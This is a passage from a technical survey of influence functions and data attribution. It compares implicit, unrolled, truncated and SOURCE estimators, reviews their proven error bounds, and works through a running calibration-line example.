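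Their own method tracks each leave-one-out model during training. At every step, it approximates that model's gradient by linearizing around the full model, using the Hessian of the remaining examples. Forward accumulation is very similar but uses the Hessian of all the data. The linearization is exact on a quadratic loss, so the method would give the correct −1.18 in the calibration example. Under suitable smoothness and curvature conditions, its error in full-batch training is of order 1/N² at every step. In the simulations with 1,000 examples, it was about six to seven times as fast as exact leave-one-out training. However, it is impractical for large networks because it stores a full Hessian.

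Koh and Liang view the usual influence formula, which omits the full-data gradient, more favourably. They argue that, near a local minimum, its results correlate with those of a Newton step taken after reducing an example's weight. This is plausible because the part of the Newton step that comes from unfinished training is nearly the same for every example, so it affects the predicted size of a change much more than how examples compare.

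When retraining continues from stopped parameters, much of the change comes from the extra training, not the missing example. Bae and colleagues (2022) argue that this part is a nuisance, and define a different target that excludes it, the proximal Bregman response function. For squared error or cross-entropy, computing it means replacing the training labels with the stopped model's own predictions, so that the model is already optimal, and then re-optimizing with less weight on one example's original loss. If the objective also includes the penalty on distance from the stopped parameters that damping implies, the damped Gauss-Newton influence formula is a first-order approximation to the result.

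This explains the −1.98 in the table. Without the penalty, the target for the calibration line at step 100 is −2.20, and the formula falls 10% short of it, as it does at the minimum. The result is close to −2.00 only by accident. Bae and colleagues' target also differs from the −1.18 of the stopped run, because its new parameters come from solving the modified problem fully, including in the flat direction where the original run had made little progress. In their experiments, the discrepancy due to unfinished training shrank with more epochs. For a small transformer, it was the largest of the five discrepancies they measured.

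### Early stopping as regularisation

Stopping early limits how far the parameters move in flat directions, much as a penalty on their size does. Ridge regression adds such a penalty, λ times the squared length of the parameter vector, to a least-squares problem. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares ridge regression with gradient flow started from zero and run for time t. In a direction with curvature σ, gradient flow reaches the fraction 1 − e^(−tσ) of the full least-squares coefficient, and ridge regression reaches σ/(σ + λ). When λ = 1/t, these fractions match those for a long truncated series and its damped approximation, respectively.

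Ali and colleagues also give an exact equivalence. With a small enough step size, the parameters after T steps from zero solve a least-squares problem with the penalty θᵀQθ, where Q has the same eigenvectors as H and the eigenvalues

σ / [(1 − ασ)^(−T) − 1].

This penalty is strongest in flat directions and weakens as training continues. For the calibration line after 100 steps, it is 0.0154 for the slope and practically zero for the intercept, whereas the ridge approximation would use 0.02 for both. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a numerical method for recovering such hidden penalties on this kind of problem. Solving the regression with the recovered penalty reproduced the weights of a run stopped at step 500.

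The exact penalty leads to another way of writing the response. Treat the stopped parameters as the optimum of the penalised problem, and apply implicit differentiation with Q held fixed. The response is

−(1/N)(H + Q)⁻¹ g(T),

where g(T) is the example's gradient at the stopped parameters. Since (H + Q)⁻¹ equals H⁻¹(I − M^T), this is exactly the T-term Neumann series applied to the final gradient. The matched series thus has a precise meaning at unfinished parameters. It is the influence function of the penalised problem, with the penalty held fixed.

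But Q depends on H, so giving an example more weight changes H and therefore the penalty, which accounts for the rest of the response. In one dimension at T = 200, the fixed-penalty part is 86.5 for e₀ = 1, and the change in the penalty adds 13.7 to give 100.2. For e₀ = −1, the fixed-penalty part is 40.1, and the change in the penalty subtracts 13.7 to give 26.4. If training starts away from zero, the penalty applies to the distance from the starting point. In ordinary ridge regression, the penalty does not change, because the user sets λ independently of the example's weight.

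Most research on this analogy compares prediction error. Ali and colleagues prove that the estimation risk of gradient flow at time t, meaning the expected squared error in its parameters, is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. When both methods are tuned optimally and their risks are averaged over random true parameters, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the connection from gradient descent to a wider family of methods, using inequalities that hold for any dataset.

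Later work disagrees about which kind of regularisation is better. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds a setting in which optimal explicit regularisation can be nearly statistically efficient while optimal early stopping cannot. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) concludes that implicit regularisation dominates explicit regularisation. Neither result would settle the question for influence, because two methods can have almost the same prediction error and still respond differently to a change in one example's weight, as the contribution from the changing penalty shows.

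### Influence that peaks and changes sign

If the response depends on T, the same training example can help a prediction at one point in training and harm it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) studies this directly.

They first trained a two-layer linear network to map objects to their features. Such a network learns broad categories before narrow ones, first separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made its predictions for sparrows worse. Influence peaked around the time the network began to learn each new distinction.

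Lee and colleagues checked these results by removing each object, retraining and comparing the losses at every time t, which applies the stopped-run definition along the whole path. The measured changes followed a similar pattern to the estimates. They also removed objects only during short windows of training, and the effect was largest when the window coincided with the estimated peak.

Their main estimator is a third method, the Bayesian influence function, which samples many parameter settings around a checkpoint and measures how the losses on two examples vary together. If they tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to one example should reduce the loss on the other. The method needs no inverse Hessian and works at any checkpoint.

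Lee and colleagues predict peaks and sign changes from a theory in which training passes through abrupt transitions. If the sampled parameters are split between an old solution and a new one, the losses vary together partly because they differ between the two solutions, and that contribution is greatest when the split is even. The retraining results fit this theory, but a sign change alone is weak evidence for it, because the response of the one-parameter quadratic with e₀ = −2 also changes sign after step 251, even though the quadratic has no transition.

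The same paper applied the estimator to checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and grouped tokens by their role in the text. The influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change at around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier research had found a similar rise and fall in the circuit that copies such patterns. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict each other very early in training, but the relationship soon reversed.

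The Pythia experiments did not include leave-one-out retraining, so these curves are estimates of influence, not measurements. In a smaller language model, giving repeated patterns more weight just as the copying circuit began to form sped up the circuit's development much more than doing so earlier, which offers some support for the estimates.

Lee and colleagues warn that unrolled scores could hide such changes because contributions of opposite sign cancel when added, though the total can still be right for the final model. Reverse accumulation computes a contribution for each use of an example before adding them up, so someone who wants to know when the example mattered can keep the contributions separate.

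## What error bounds have been proved for each estimator?

A predicted retraining effect can be wrong for two reasons. The derivative may be inaccurate, and even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line approximation to the effect of removing an example. Write θ(ε) for the trained parameters, r for their exact derivative at ε = 0, and r̂ for an estimate of r. Removing the example changes the parameters by θ(−1) − θ(0), and the estimator predicts −r̂, so

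retraining effect − prediction = [θ(−1) − θ(0) + r] + [r̂ − r].

The left bracket is the error of the linear approximation, and the right bracket is the error in the derivative. In the calibration example, refitting without the suspect reading changes the prediction at x = 0.3 by −2.00. The exact derivative gives an estimate of −1.80, and the 100-term Neumann series gives −0.98. The total error of the series estimate is therefore −1.02, of which −0.20 comes from the linear approximation and −0.82 from truncation.

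How much of an estimator's error comes from the linear approximation depends on whether θ(ε) means the optimum or the parameters after T steps. Full unrolling gives the exact derivative of the parameters after T steps, so if those parameters are the target, all of its error comes from the linear approximation. Most of the theorems below bound the error relative to the derivative at the optimum, and only a few compare an estimate with retraining.

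### Implicit estimates from an unfinished model

The implicit formula requires the exact optimum and the exact solution of a linear system, but in practice programs only approximate both. Pedregosa (2016), in *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient*, analyzed an algorithm that trains until the parameters are within a chosen distance τ of the optimum, then solves the linear system until its residual is at most τ. He proved that if τ is small enough, the error in the hypergradient is at most a constant times τ.

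The theorem assumes that the Hessian is invertible at the optimum, that the second derivatives of the training loss and the first derivatives of the outer loss change at a limited rate, and that the hyperparameters lie in a bounded convex region. It holds because the Hessian stays invertible close to the optimum, where the formula varies smoothly with its inputs. The theorem gives no value for the constant. Pedregosa also proved that a whole tuning run converges if the tolerances have a finite sum, for example if the k-th update uses a tolerance of 1/k².

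*Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) extended the error bound to training losses with kinks. It also points out a practical difficulty, which is that most software stops on a criterion other than the distance from the optimum. Such a criterion can be met while the parameters are still far from the optimum. For the calibration line, after 100 steps from zero, the gradient has shrunk to less than 2% of its initial length, but the parameters are still at 57% of their initial distance from the optimum.

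In 2020, Grazzi and colleagues gave explicit constants and a rate for any number of steps, but they needed a stronger assumption for the series solver, that the training step is a contraction everywhere. One step must shrink the distance between any two parameter vectors to at most ρ times its previous value, for some fixed ρ below 1. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate satisfies this if the loss is strongly convex and its curvature has an upper limit. Strongly convex means that the curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction at every point.

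A short derivation gives the rate. Let r* be the response at the optimum, and let d be the distance of the trained parameters from the optimum. The solver uses the update Jacobian M and the push b at the trained parameters. If both change at a limited rate, there is a constant C such that using these values instead of the correct ones adds an error of at most Cd per iteration. Each iteration also shrinks the existing error by at least a factor ρ. After J terms, therefore,

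error ≤ ρ^J ‖r*‖ + C d (1 − ρ^J)/(1 − ρ).

The term with ρ^J is the truncation error. The other term comes from evaluating the formula at parameters that have not fully converged. Only more training can reduce it, and adding terms to the series makes it slightly larger. If training took T steps from an initial distance D, d is at most ρ^T D. The full theorem includes another term, also proportional to d, because the gradient of the measured output changes between the trained parameters and the optimum.

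### The faster rate of conjugate gradients

A different solver changes only the truncation term. For a symmetric positive-definite matrix with condition number κ = L/μ, Grazzi and colleagues use the standard result that J iterations of conjugate gradient reduce the initial error to at most the fraction

2√κ × [(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]^J.

The truncated series is one weighted sum of v, Hv, H²v and so on. Conjugate gradient finds the best such sum, with error measured in a norm that depends on H, so it needs far fewer products with H. With a condition number of 10⁴, its error bound guarantees 1% accuracy after about 500 iterations, whereas the series needs about 46,000 terms. For the calibration line, the bound gives 38 iterations, compared with 459 terms at α = 1. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient needs only as many iterations as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues, so it would finish the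 calibration line in two.

Grazzi and colleagues compared the methods on four synthetic problems, including regularised logistic regression and kernel regression. Conjugate gradient gave the most accurate hypergradients on average, followed by the series and then unrolling. However, both solvers were far from convergence with only ten iterations. The bound assumes exact products with H, not the noisy ones that mini-batches give.

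*Bilevel Optimization* (2020), by Ji and colleagues, analyses complete tuning runs, in which each training run and each linear solve starts from the previous result. According to *Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (2021), a longer presentation of the same analysis, the implicit method needs fewer Hessian-vector products by a factor of order √κ, and fewer products with the mixed derivatives, which describe how the hyperparameters affect the gradient, by a factor of order κ.

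Over a training run of about κ steps, unrolling uses a Hessian-vector product and a mixed product at every step, so about κ of each. Conjugate gradient uses only about √κ Hessian-vector products and one mixed product at the end, which explains both savings. In attribution, the mixed products are dot products with the training examples' gradients. The implicit method computes these gradients once, at the final parameters, while unrolling computes them each time training uses an example.

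The 2020 analysis of unrolling assumed that the inner problem's optimum stays bounded during tuning. *Will Bilevel Optimizers Benefit from Loops* (2022) removed this assumption and covered any number of training steps per update.

### Unrolling towards the derivative at the optimum

The derivation for the implicit method needs only one change to cover unrolling. Step t of the recursion uses the Jacobian and push at θ(t), which may be as far as ρ^t D from the optimum. This adds an error of at most Cρ^t D, and the remaining T − 1 − t steps shrink it to at most C D ρ^(T−1). All T steps have this same limit, so

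error ≤ ρ^T ‖r*‖ + C D T ρ^(T−1).

The bound has the form (a + bT)ρ^T. Grazzi and colleagues proved it in 2020 under the same contraction assumption, and they knew of no earlier rate for unrolling that holds at every finite T. Mehmood and colleagues proved essentially the same rate in 2026 and used it to explain the early rise in error known as the curse of unrolling. The factor T comes from summing the errors from all steps, and the rise is worse when C is larger. A smaller learning rate reduces C because the Jacobian and the push change more slowly, but it also brings ρ closer to 1.

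With J = T, the implicit bound is always smaller. It has ρ^T(1 + ρ + ... + ρ^(T−1)) in place of Tρ^(T−1), because the implicit method evaluates every factor at the final parameters, which are closest to the optimum. Grazzi and colleagues conclude that the implicit method probably converges faster. They do not claim to have proved this, since both results are only upper bounds on the error. They list the tightness of the bounds as an open question.

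Scieur and colleagues obtained sharper results in 2022 for the special case of quadratic losses whose Hessian commutes with its derivative. Gradient descent multiplies the initial distance from the optimum by (I − αH)^T, and differentiating this power with respect to the hyperparameter brings down a factor T. If the starting parameters do not depend on the hyperparameter, the error is at most the largest value, over curvatures σ between μ and L, of

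|1 − ασ|^(T−1) × {[1 + (T − 1)ασ] ‖r*‖ + αT G}.

For influence, G is the length of the example's gradient at the starting parameters, divided by N. The next table gives the bound as a multiple of ‖r*‖ for a condition number of 100 and G = 0. It compares α = 1/L with α = 2/(L + μ), the learning rate with the best worst-case guarantee for reaching the optimum.

| Steps T | Bound with α = 1/L | Bound with α = 2/(L + μ) |
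|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.91 | 37 |
| 500 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000004 |

With the larger learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum in the steepest direction and lands almost as far away on the other side. The error in that direction shrinks slowly, while its factor 1 + (T − 1)ασ grows by nearly 2 per step. The bound peaks at about 37 times the initial error after about 50 steps, and both the peak and the number of steps to reach it grow in proportion to the condition number. The smaller learning rate avoids the peak, but after 1,000 steps it leaves an error about a hundred times larger than the larger rate does.

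Scieur and colleagues saw the same two phases in experiments with logistic regression and with a Hessian that does not commute with its derivative, so neither assumption seems essential. They also note that the early rise appears in the 2020 plots by Grazzi and colleagues, who do not discuss it.

A better optimiser does not remove the problem. The Chebyshev method adds carefully chosen momentum to gradient descent and has the best worst-case rate on quadratic losses. Its derivative bound contains T² instead of T, and it peaks sooner, after a number of steps proportional to √κ. Scieur and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any method that uses only gradients, and for any T, there is a quadratic problem on which the derivative keeps at least the fraction

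2/(ξ^T + ξ^(−T)), with ξ = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1),

of its initial error. Since ξ is also the factor in the conjugate-gradient bound, unrolling cannot have a better geometric rate in the worst case than conjugate gradient has for the linear system. They designed an optimiser whose derivatives avoid the large initial rise, but its guarantee covers only quadratic losses. It is also of little use for attribution, where the training run has usually already happened.

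### Differentiating only the last W steps

*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* compares the derivative through the last W steps with the derivative through all T. If the loss is strongly convex and α is at most 1/L, the difference in the predicted output is at most

[ρ^W/(αμ)] × (length of the output's gradient) × (largest push in the skipped steps), where ρ = 1 − αμ.

At least W later Jacobians multiply the contribution from each skipped step, and each Jacobian scales the contribution's size by at most ρ. Summing these contributions gives a geometric series, which produces the factor 1/(αμ).

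A second version assumes strong convexity only near the last W steps. Earlier Jacobians may then stretch a vector, though by no more than a factor of 2 each, and the bound becomes

2^(T−W+1) × ρ^W × (length of the output's gradient) × (largest push in the skipped steps).

With T = 1,000 and W = 900, the power of two is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so the bound is useful only if the last 900 steps contract strongly, with ρ below about 0.92.

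For hyperparameter tuning, the same paper also proves that, under further conditions, moving against the truncated derivative reduces the outer loss even with W = 1, and that tuning converges to a point where the exact hypergradient is zero. One condition is that any direct effect of the hyperparameters on the outer loss must not conflict with their effect through training, and a counterexample shows that the result can fail without it. This guarantee is too weak for attribution, because a direction can reduce the loss when its dot product with the true gradient has the right sign, even if the scores of many individual examples are badly wrong.

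Mehmood and colleagues bounded the distance from the truncated derivative to the derivative at the optimum in 2026:

error ≤ ρ^W ‖r*‖ + C D W ρ^(T−1).

Truncation replaces T with W in the path-dependent term of the full-unrolling bound, but it also replaces ρ^T with the larger ρ^W in front of ‖r*‖, so it can raise or lower the bound. In the one-parameter example of the previous section, where the response at the optimum is 100 and the starting distance is 1, keeping the last 400 of 500 steps raises the bound from 28.7 to 29.9. If the saved computation is used for 300 more training steps, the bound falls to 17.1.

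Choosing how many steps to skip for a fixed amount of computation is a convex problem, so the best number is easy to compute if the constants are known. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are usually unknown, and that the procedure minimises an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself. If the contraction holds only near the optimum, both of their bounds apply only late in training.

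### Bounds against an actual rerun

In 2019, Hara and colleagues compared their unrolled estimate with the true effect of leaving out one example's gradient in a rerun with the same starting parameters and batches. Their theorems cover one pass through the data, so each example appears once. The derivative is exact for this run, so the theorems bound the error of the linear approximation.

In the convex theorem, the curvature of every example's loss lies between μ and L, and no learning rate exceeds 1/L. Write h(a) for the length of the example's push after every later step has multiplied it by 1 − ηa, where η is that step's learning rate. The bound is

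error ≤ √(2[h(μ)² + h(L)²]).

The proof uses only the lengths of the true change and the estimate. Both lengths lie between h(L) and h(μ), because the later steps shrink a vector at most as fast as curvature L would and at least as fast as curvature μ would. The theorem's bound is too loose to show that the estimate is accurate, since it is at least 1.4h(μ) and always predicting zero has an error of at most h(μ). The proof also appears to have a gap, because it needs a limit on the angle between the two vectors that does not follow from their lengths. The triangle inequality gives a bound of 2h(μ) without that limit.

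The three-step calibration run shows how loose the bound can be. If the suspect reading is only in the first batch, removing it changes the parameters by a vector of length 1.08, and the estimate is exact because the loss is quadratic. The theorem's bound on the error is still 5.8 when computed from the curvatures of the batch loss, which are all the proof needs. The bound is no tighter for a quadratic loss because it does not depend on how fast the Hessian changes. The 1/N² error bound by Luo and colleagues for full-batch training is more informative, because the effect of removing an example is of order 1/N.

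The non-convex theorem does measure changes in the Hessian. It assumes gradients of length at most G, curvature of at most L, a Hessian that changes by at most K per unit of distance, and a constant learning rate of order γ/√T. The error is then at most

e^(O(γL√T)) × γ² T G² K/L.

At each step, linearising the gradient adds an error proportional to K times the squared distance between the original run and the rerun. Each later step can multiply this error by up to 1 + ηL, and over the whole run these multiplications produce the exponential factor. For 10,000 steps with γL = 1, and taking the unspecified constant in the exponent to be 1, that factor is about 10⁴³. The proof also bounds the distance between the two runs as if they moved apart at full speed from the start, although they differ in only one gradient. The theorem shows that the error is finite without strong convexity, but the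 bound is far too large to show whether an estimate for a real network is accurate.

### The error of the linear approximation at the optimum

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, study the remaining part of the decomposition. They assume that training reaches the optimum and that the inverse Hessian is exact, and compare the influence function with complete retraining after k examples are removed. They also analyse the Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data instead of all the data. The Newton step is exact for quadratic losses, so it would give the correct −2.00 for the calibration line instead of −1.80. It takes more computation because it requires a separate inverse for each set of removed examples.

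Earlier guarantees for the Newton step had errors of order

A B³ k² G²,

where A limits how fast the Hessian of the total loss changes, B is the largest size of its inverse after the removal, and G is the largest gradient of a single example. Both limits have to hold for all possible parameters. Logistic regression without a penalty violates this requirement, because its curvature goes to zero as the parameters grow.

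Rubinstein and Hopkins need strong convexity and a slowly changing Hessian only near the Newton step. Under these conditions, the step ends close to a local minimum of the loss on the remaining data. They first prove that the gradient after the step is small, then that a loss with enough curvature must have a minimum nearby. If the loss is convex everywhere, that minimum is the retrained model.

To see how the errors scale, they applied the theorem to logistic regression with p independent Gaussian inputs, with k and p both much smaller than √N. When the k removed examples are chosen at random, the average errors are, up to logarithmic factors,

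- Newton step: kp/N²
- difference between the Newton step and the influence function: (k^(3/2) p^(1/2) + k^(1/2) p^(3/2))/N².

These upper and lower bounds match, and none of the other theorems about the linear approximation gives matching bounds. When p is much larger than k, the difference between the influence function and the Newton step is much larger than the Newton step's own error, so this difference also gives the influence function's error.

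These errors are easier to interpret relative to the effect of removal. In this model, each example's gradient has a length of about √p, and k random gradients add up to about √(kp). Dividing by curvature of order N gives an effect of about √(kp)/N. The relative error is then roughly √(kp)/N for the Newton step and (k + p)/N for the influence function. For a single example, the influence function's relative error is about p/N, which is also the average leverage in linear regression and matches the 2/20 shortfall for the calibration line. With a million examples and 100 inputs, ignoring constants, the relative error from removing one example is about 0.001% for the Newton step and 0.01% for the influence function.

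For the worst possible choice of k removed examples, the Newton step's error rises to order (k² + kp)/N², and its difference from the influence function rises to order (k² + k^(1/2) p^(3/2))/N². Once k is much larger than p, both are of order k²/N², so the theorem no longer shows that the Newton step is more accurate than the influence function. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for larger k and p when the removed examples are random, but they have not proved it.

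### Comparing the theorems

The table omits constants except where they decide whether a bound is useful.

| Theorem | Estimate | Compared with | Main assumptions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedregosa, 2016 | Implicit | Derivative at the optimum | Invertible Hessian at the optimum | Order τ |
| Grazzi and colleagues, 2020 | Implicit, J-term series | Derivative at the optimum | Contraction | ρ^T + ρ^J |
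| Grazzi and colleagues, 2020 | Unrolled | Derivative at the optimum | Contraction | (a + bT)ρ^T |
| Scieur and colleagues, 2022 | Unrolled | Derivative at the optimum | Quadratic loss, commuting Hessian | Same form, with an early peak for large α |
| *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, 2018 | Last W steps | Full unrolled derivative | Strong convexity, α ≤ 1/L | ρ^W/(αμ) |
| Mehmood and colleagues, 2026 | Last W steps | Derivative at the optimum | Contraction | ρ^W + Wρ^(T−1) |
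| Hara and colleagues, 2019 | Unrolled | Rerun with the same batches | Strong convexity, one epoch | Between 1.4 and 2 times h(μ) |
| Hara and colleagues, 2019 | Unrolled | Rerun with the same batches | Slowly changing Hessian, one epoch | e^(O(γL√T)) γ²T |
| Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026 | Exact influence function | Retraining to the optimum | Logistic regression, Gaussian inputs | p^(3/2)/N² for one random example |

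The one-parameter quadratic from the previous section makes it possible to check the two main bounds for the derivative at the optimum. It has α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.995, and the response at the optimum is 100 in units of −1/N. M is constant, and the push changes by 0.5 per unit of distance, so C = 0.5. If training starts at distance D = 1 and the series has as many terms as the run has steps, the bounds are

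- unrolled: 100ρ^T + 0.5Tρ^(T−1)
- implicit: 100ρ^T + 100ρ^T(1 − ρ^T).

The last two columns below give the actual errors when training starts at e₀ = 1, one unit above the optimum.

| T and J | Unrolled bound | Implicit bound | Unrolled error, e₀ = 1 | Implicit error, e₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.0 | 84.5 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| 200 | 73.6 | 59.9 | 0.2 | 13.5 |
| 500 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
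| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.004 |

When training starts one unit below the optimum instead, both errors equal their bounds, so no tighter bound is possible from these constants alone. From this start, the implicit estimate is more accurate throughout. From e₀ = 1, unrolling is more accurate at 100 and 200 steps because its truncation and path-dependent errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. The bounds do not reflect this cancellation because they depend on the distance from the optimum but not on the direction.

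A perfect linear solver would reduce the implicit bound at 200 steps from 59.9 to 36.7, and the rest comes from unfinished training.

### Which guarantees are missing for deep networks

Work on hypergradients still relies on the contraction assumption. For example, *Iteration Complexity of Frank-Wolfe and Its Variants for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) takes its error bounds for both estimators from Grazzi and colleagues. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation* (2024) extends the deterministic rates to update maps that are not differentiable everywhere and analyses random sampling, but its inner problem is still a fixed-point equation.

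A neural network with a flat direction has a contraction factor of at least 1, so the bounds above do not shrink with more steps. Damping restores a guarantee for the linear solver if the curvature matrix has no negative eigenvalues. That guarantee bounds the solver's distance from the damped formula, but it does not bound how far the damped formula is from the result of retraining.

Theoretical results for large networks often apply to a smaller inner problem. Gong and colleagues used Neumann-series hypergradients with transformers in 2025, but their theorem requires a strongly convex inner loss. In their main example, the inner problem trains only the prediction head, the final part of the network, and the outer problem trains the rest. In attribution, the inner problem usually includes the whole network.

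The implicit formula assumes that the gradient is zero where it is applied, and this assumption can also fail. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence for language models using only forward passes. It applies the formula at a pretrained checkpoint without first training on the reference data, so the gradient there may not be zero. The paper therefore describes the score as a local proxy, which has the classical interpretation only when that gradient is zero.

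Grazzi and colleagues trained networks whose internal state is a fixed point, with and without a constraint that keeps the update contractive. All the estimators worked with the constraint, but without it, training with implicit estimates was stable at only a few learning rates, while unrolling was less affected. This suggests that the ordering of the estimators in the convex bounds may not hold for deep networks.

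For unrolling, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove an almost-sure limit that covers non-convex losses but gives no rate, and Hara and colleagues prove a non-convex theorem with a rate that is exponential in √T. Both results are for plain SGD, whereas language models usually train with Adam. Rubinstein and Hopkins use local conditions that are weaker than global convexity but still exclude flat directions. On a non-convex loss, these conditions guarantee only that some local minimum lies near the Newton step, and retraining from a new random start may end at a different minimum.

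## Can unrolling be reduced to a formula like the implicit one?

Unrolling can be approximately reduced to a similar formula. SOURCE (Segmented statiOnary UnRolling for Counterfactual Estimation), a 2024 method by Bae and colleagues, replaces the thousands of update Jacobians in the unrolled sum with a few functions of an average Hessian. It needs only a handful of saved models (checkpoints). The result resembles the damped implicit formula, except that the length of the training run sets the damping.

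### Averaging within a segment

SOURCE starts from the exact unrolled response, in which the Jacobians of all later steps multiply each use of the example. Bae and colleagues cut the training run into segments and group the Jacobians by segment. This grouping is exact. They then make three changes:

1. They average over the random choice of batches. An example appears in a batch of B on average B/N times, so the average push at each step is −(η/N) g.
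2. Within a segment, they replace the gradient, the Hessian and the learning rate of each step with their averages over the segment, written g, H and η from here on.
3. They treat different steps, and different segments, as statistically independent, so that the average of a product of Jacobians equals the product of their averages.

Every step in a segment now has the Jacobian I − ηH. If the segment has K steps, any influence that existed before it is multiplied by

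(I − ηH)^K ≈ exp(−ηKH).

The exponential of a matrix keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue σ of H, here with e^(−ηKσ).

The example's uses within the segment add up to the same geometric series as in the truncated Neumann sum:

−(η/N) [I + (I − ηH) + ... + (I − ηH)^(K−1)] g ≈ −(1/N) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g.

Both expressions depend on the segment's length and learning rate only through the product ηK. The table shows their effect for ηK = 100, such as 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. The last column is used in the comparison with damping below.

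| Curvature σ | Earlier influence kept | Multiplier for g | Exact inverse 1/σ | Damped inverse, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 63 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 95 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 0 | 100% | 100 | none | 100 |

In high-curvature directions, the segment erases earlier influence and adds the full implicit response. In low-curvature directions, it keeps nearly all earlier influence and adds about ηK times the gradient, as if there were no curvature. A direction keeps more than half of its earlier influence if its curvature is below about 0.69/(ηK). The multiplier on the gradient stays finite at zero curvature, where H⁻¹ does not exist.

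### One segment and the damping it implies

If the whole run is a single segment, only the multiplier for g remains. Bae and colleagues point out that it behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so the response is approximately

−(1/N) (H + λI)⁻¹ g.

This is the damped influence function, with g and H averaged over training instead of taken from the final model. As with the truncated Neumann series, the damped multiplier can be up to about 23% too small in any one direction. Ali and colleagues note that no single λ makes the two agree in all directions.

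The damping constant usually has to be tuned by hand, but this derivation gives it a value. Wang and colleagues used the rule in their experiments with ASTRA. They trained a network on a subset of MNIST for 1,920 steps, divided into three segments of 640. The learning rate was 0.03, and momentum of 0.9 makes this equivalent to about 0.3, so λ = 1/(0.3 × 640) = 0.0052. For a version of FashionMNIST with 30% of the labels randomised, they trained for only three epochs at a third of that learning rate, and the rule gave λ = 0.10, about 20 times as much damping.

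Wang and colleagues used the same values for ordinary influence functions, which have no segments. Treating the whole MNIST run as one segment would have given a third as much damping (0.0017). The user of the rule therefore still has to choose how to divide the run, and λ depends on that choice.

### Several segments, and training in stages

For a run with three segments, write S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the matrices exp(−ηKH) of each segment, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the vectors (I − S)H⁻¹g. The complete SOURCE formula is

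response ≈ −(1/N) [q₃ + S₃q₂ + S₃S₂q₁].

Influence from a segment counts only to the extent that it remains after the later segments, so influence from the last segment counts in full. The segments can be parts of one run or separate training stages with different data. If an example was used only in the first of two stages, its response is −(1/N₁) S₂q₁, where N₁ is the number of examples in that stage.

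Suppose the laboratory trains its calibration line from zero for 200 full-batch steps on the original twenty readings, including the suspect reading of 16. It then trains for another 100 steps on twenty clean readings, ten with value 4 at x = −0.1 and ten with value 6 at x = +0.1. In both stages the learning rate is 0.5, and the curvature is 1 for the intercept and 0.01 for the slope.

During the first stage, the suspect reading's gradient averages (−10.0, −1.00). Multiplying the intercept component by 1 and the slope component by 63.2, then both by −1/20, gives responses of 0.50 and 3.16 at the end of that stage. The second stage, with ηK = 50, multiplies the intercept response by e^(−50), which is practically zero, and the slope response by e^(−0.5), or 0.61. The final response is therefore 0 for the intercept and 1.92 for the slope.

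| Calculation | Intercept response | Slope response | Effect of removal at x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit formula, both datasets pooled | 0.25 | 2.51 | −1.00 |
| SOURCE, two segments | 0.00 | 1.92 | −0.58 |
| Exact unrolling | 0.00 | 1.90 | −0.57 |
| Retraining with the reading's weight at zero | – | – | −0.61 |

The pooled formula, evaluated at the final parameters, does not account for the order of the stages, so it attributes to the suspect reading an effect on the intercept that the second stage has already erased.

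Bae and colleagues tested multi-stage attribution on two image datasets. In one, a network first trained on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then only on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing images from the first stage would affect the final network's outputs on the 30-degree digits. They gave the implicit methods the pooled data from both stages, and SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than those methods did.

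### The version for Adam

Adam and similar optimisers multiply the gradient by a preconditioner P, a positive-definite matrix that gives different parameters different step sizes. The Jacobian of a step becomes I − ηPH. Bae and colleagues also treat P as constant within a segment, so earlier influence is multiplied by exp(−ηKPH) and the segment's own contribution is

−(1/N) (I − exp(−ηKPH)) H⁻¹ g ≈ −(1/N) (H + λP⁻¹)⁻¹ g, with λ = 1/(ηK).

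The damping is now λP⁻¹, so parameters with smaller steps are damped more. For example, suppose two parameters do not interact, both have curvature 0.01, and ηK is 100. If P is 1 for one and 10 for the other, their damping constants are 0.01 and 0.001. The exponential formula multiplies their gradients by 63 and 100, and the damped approximation multiplies them by 50 and 91. The parameter with larger steps has almost reached its full implicit response.

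Unlike exact unrolling, this derivation leaves out the example's own effect on P.

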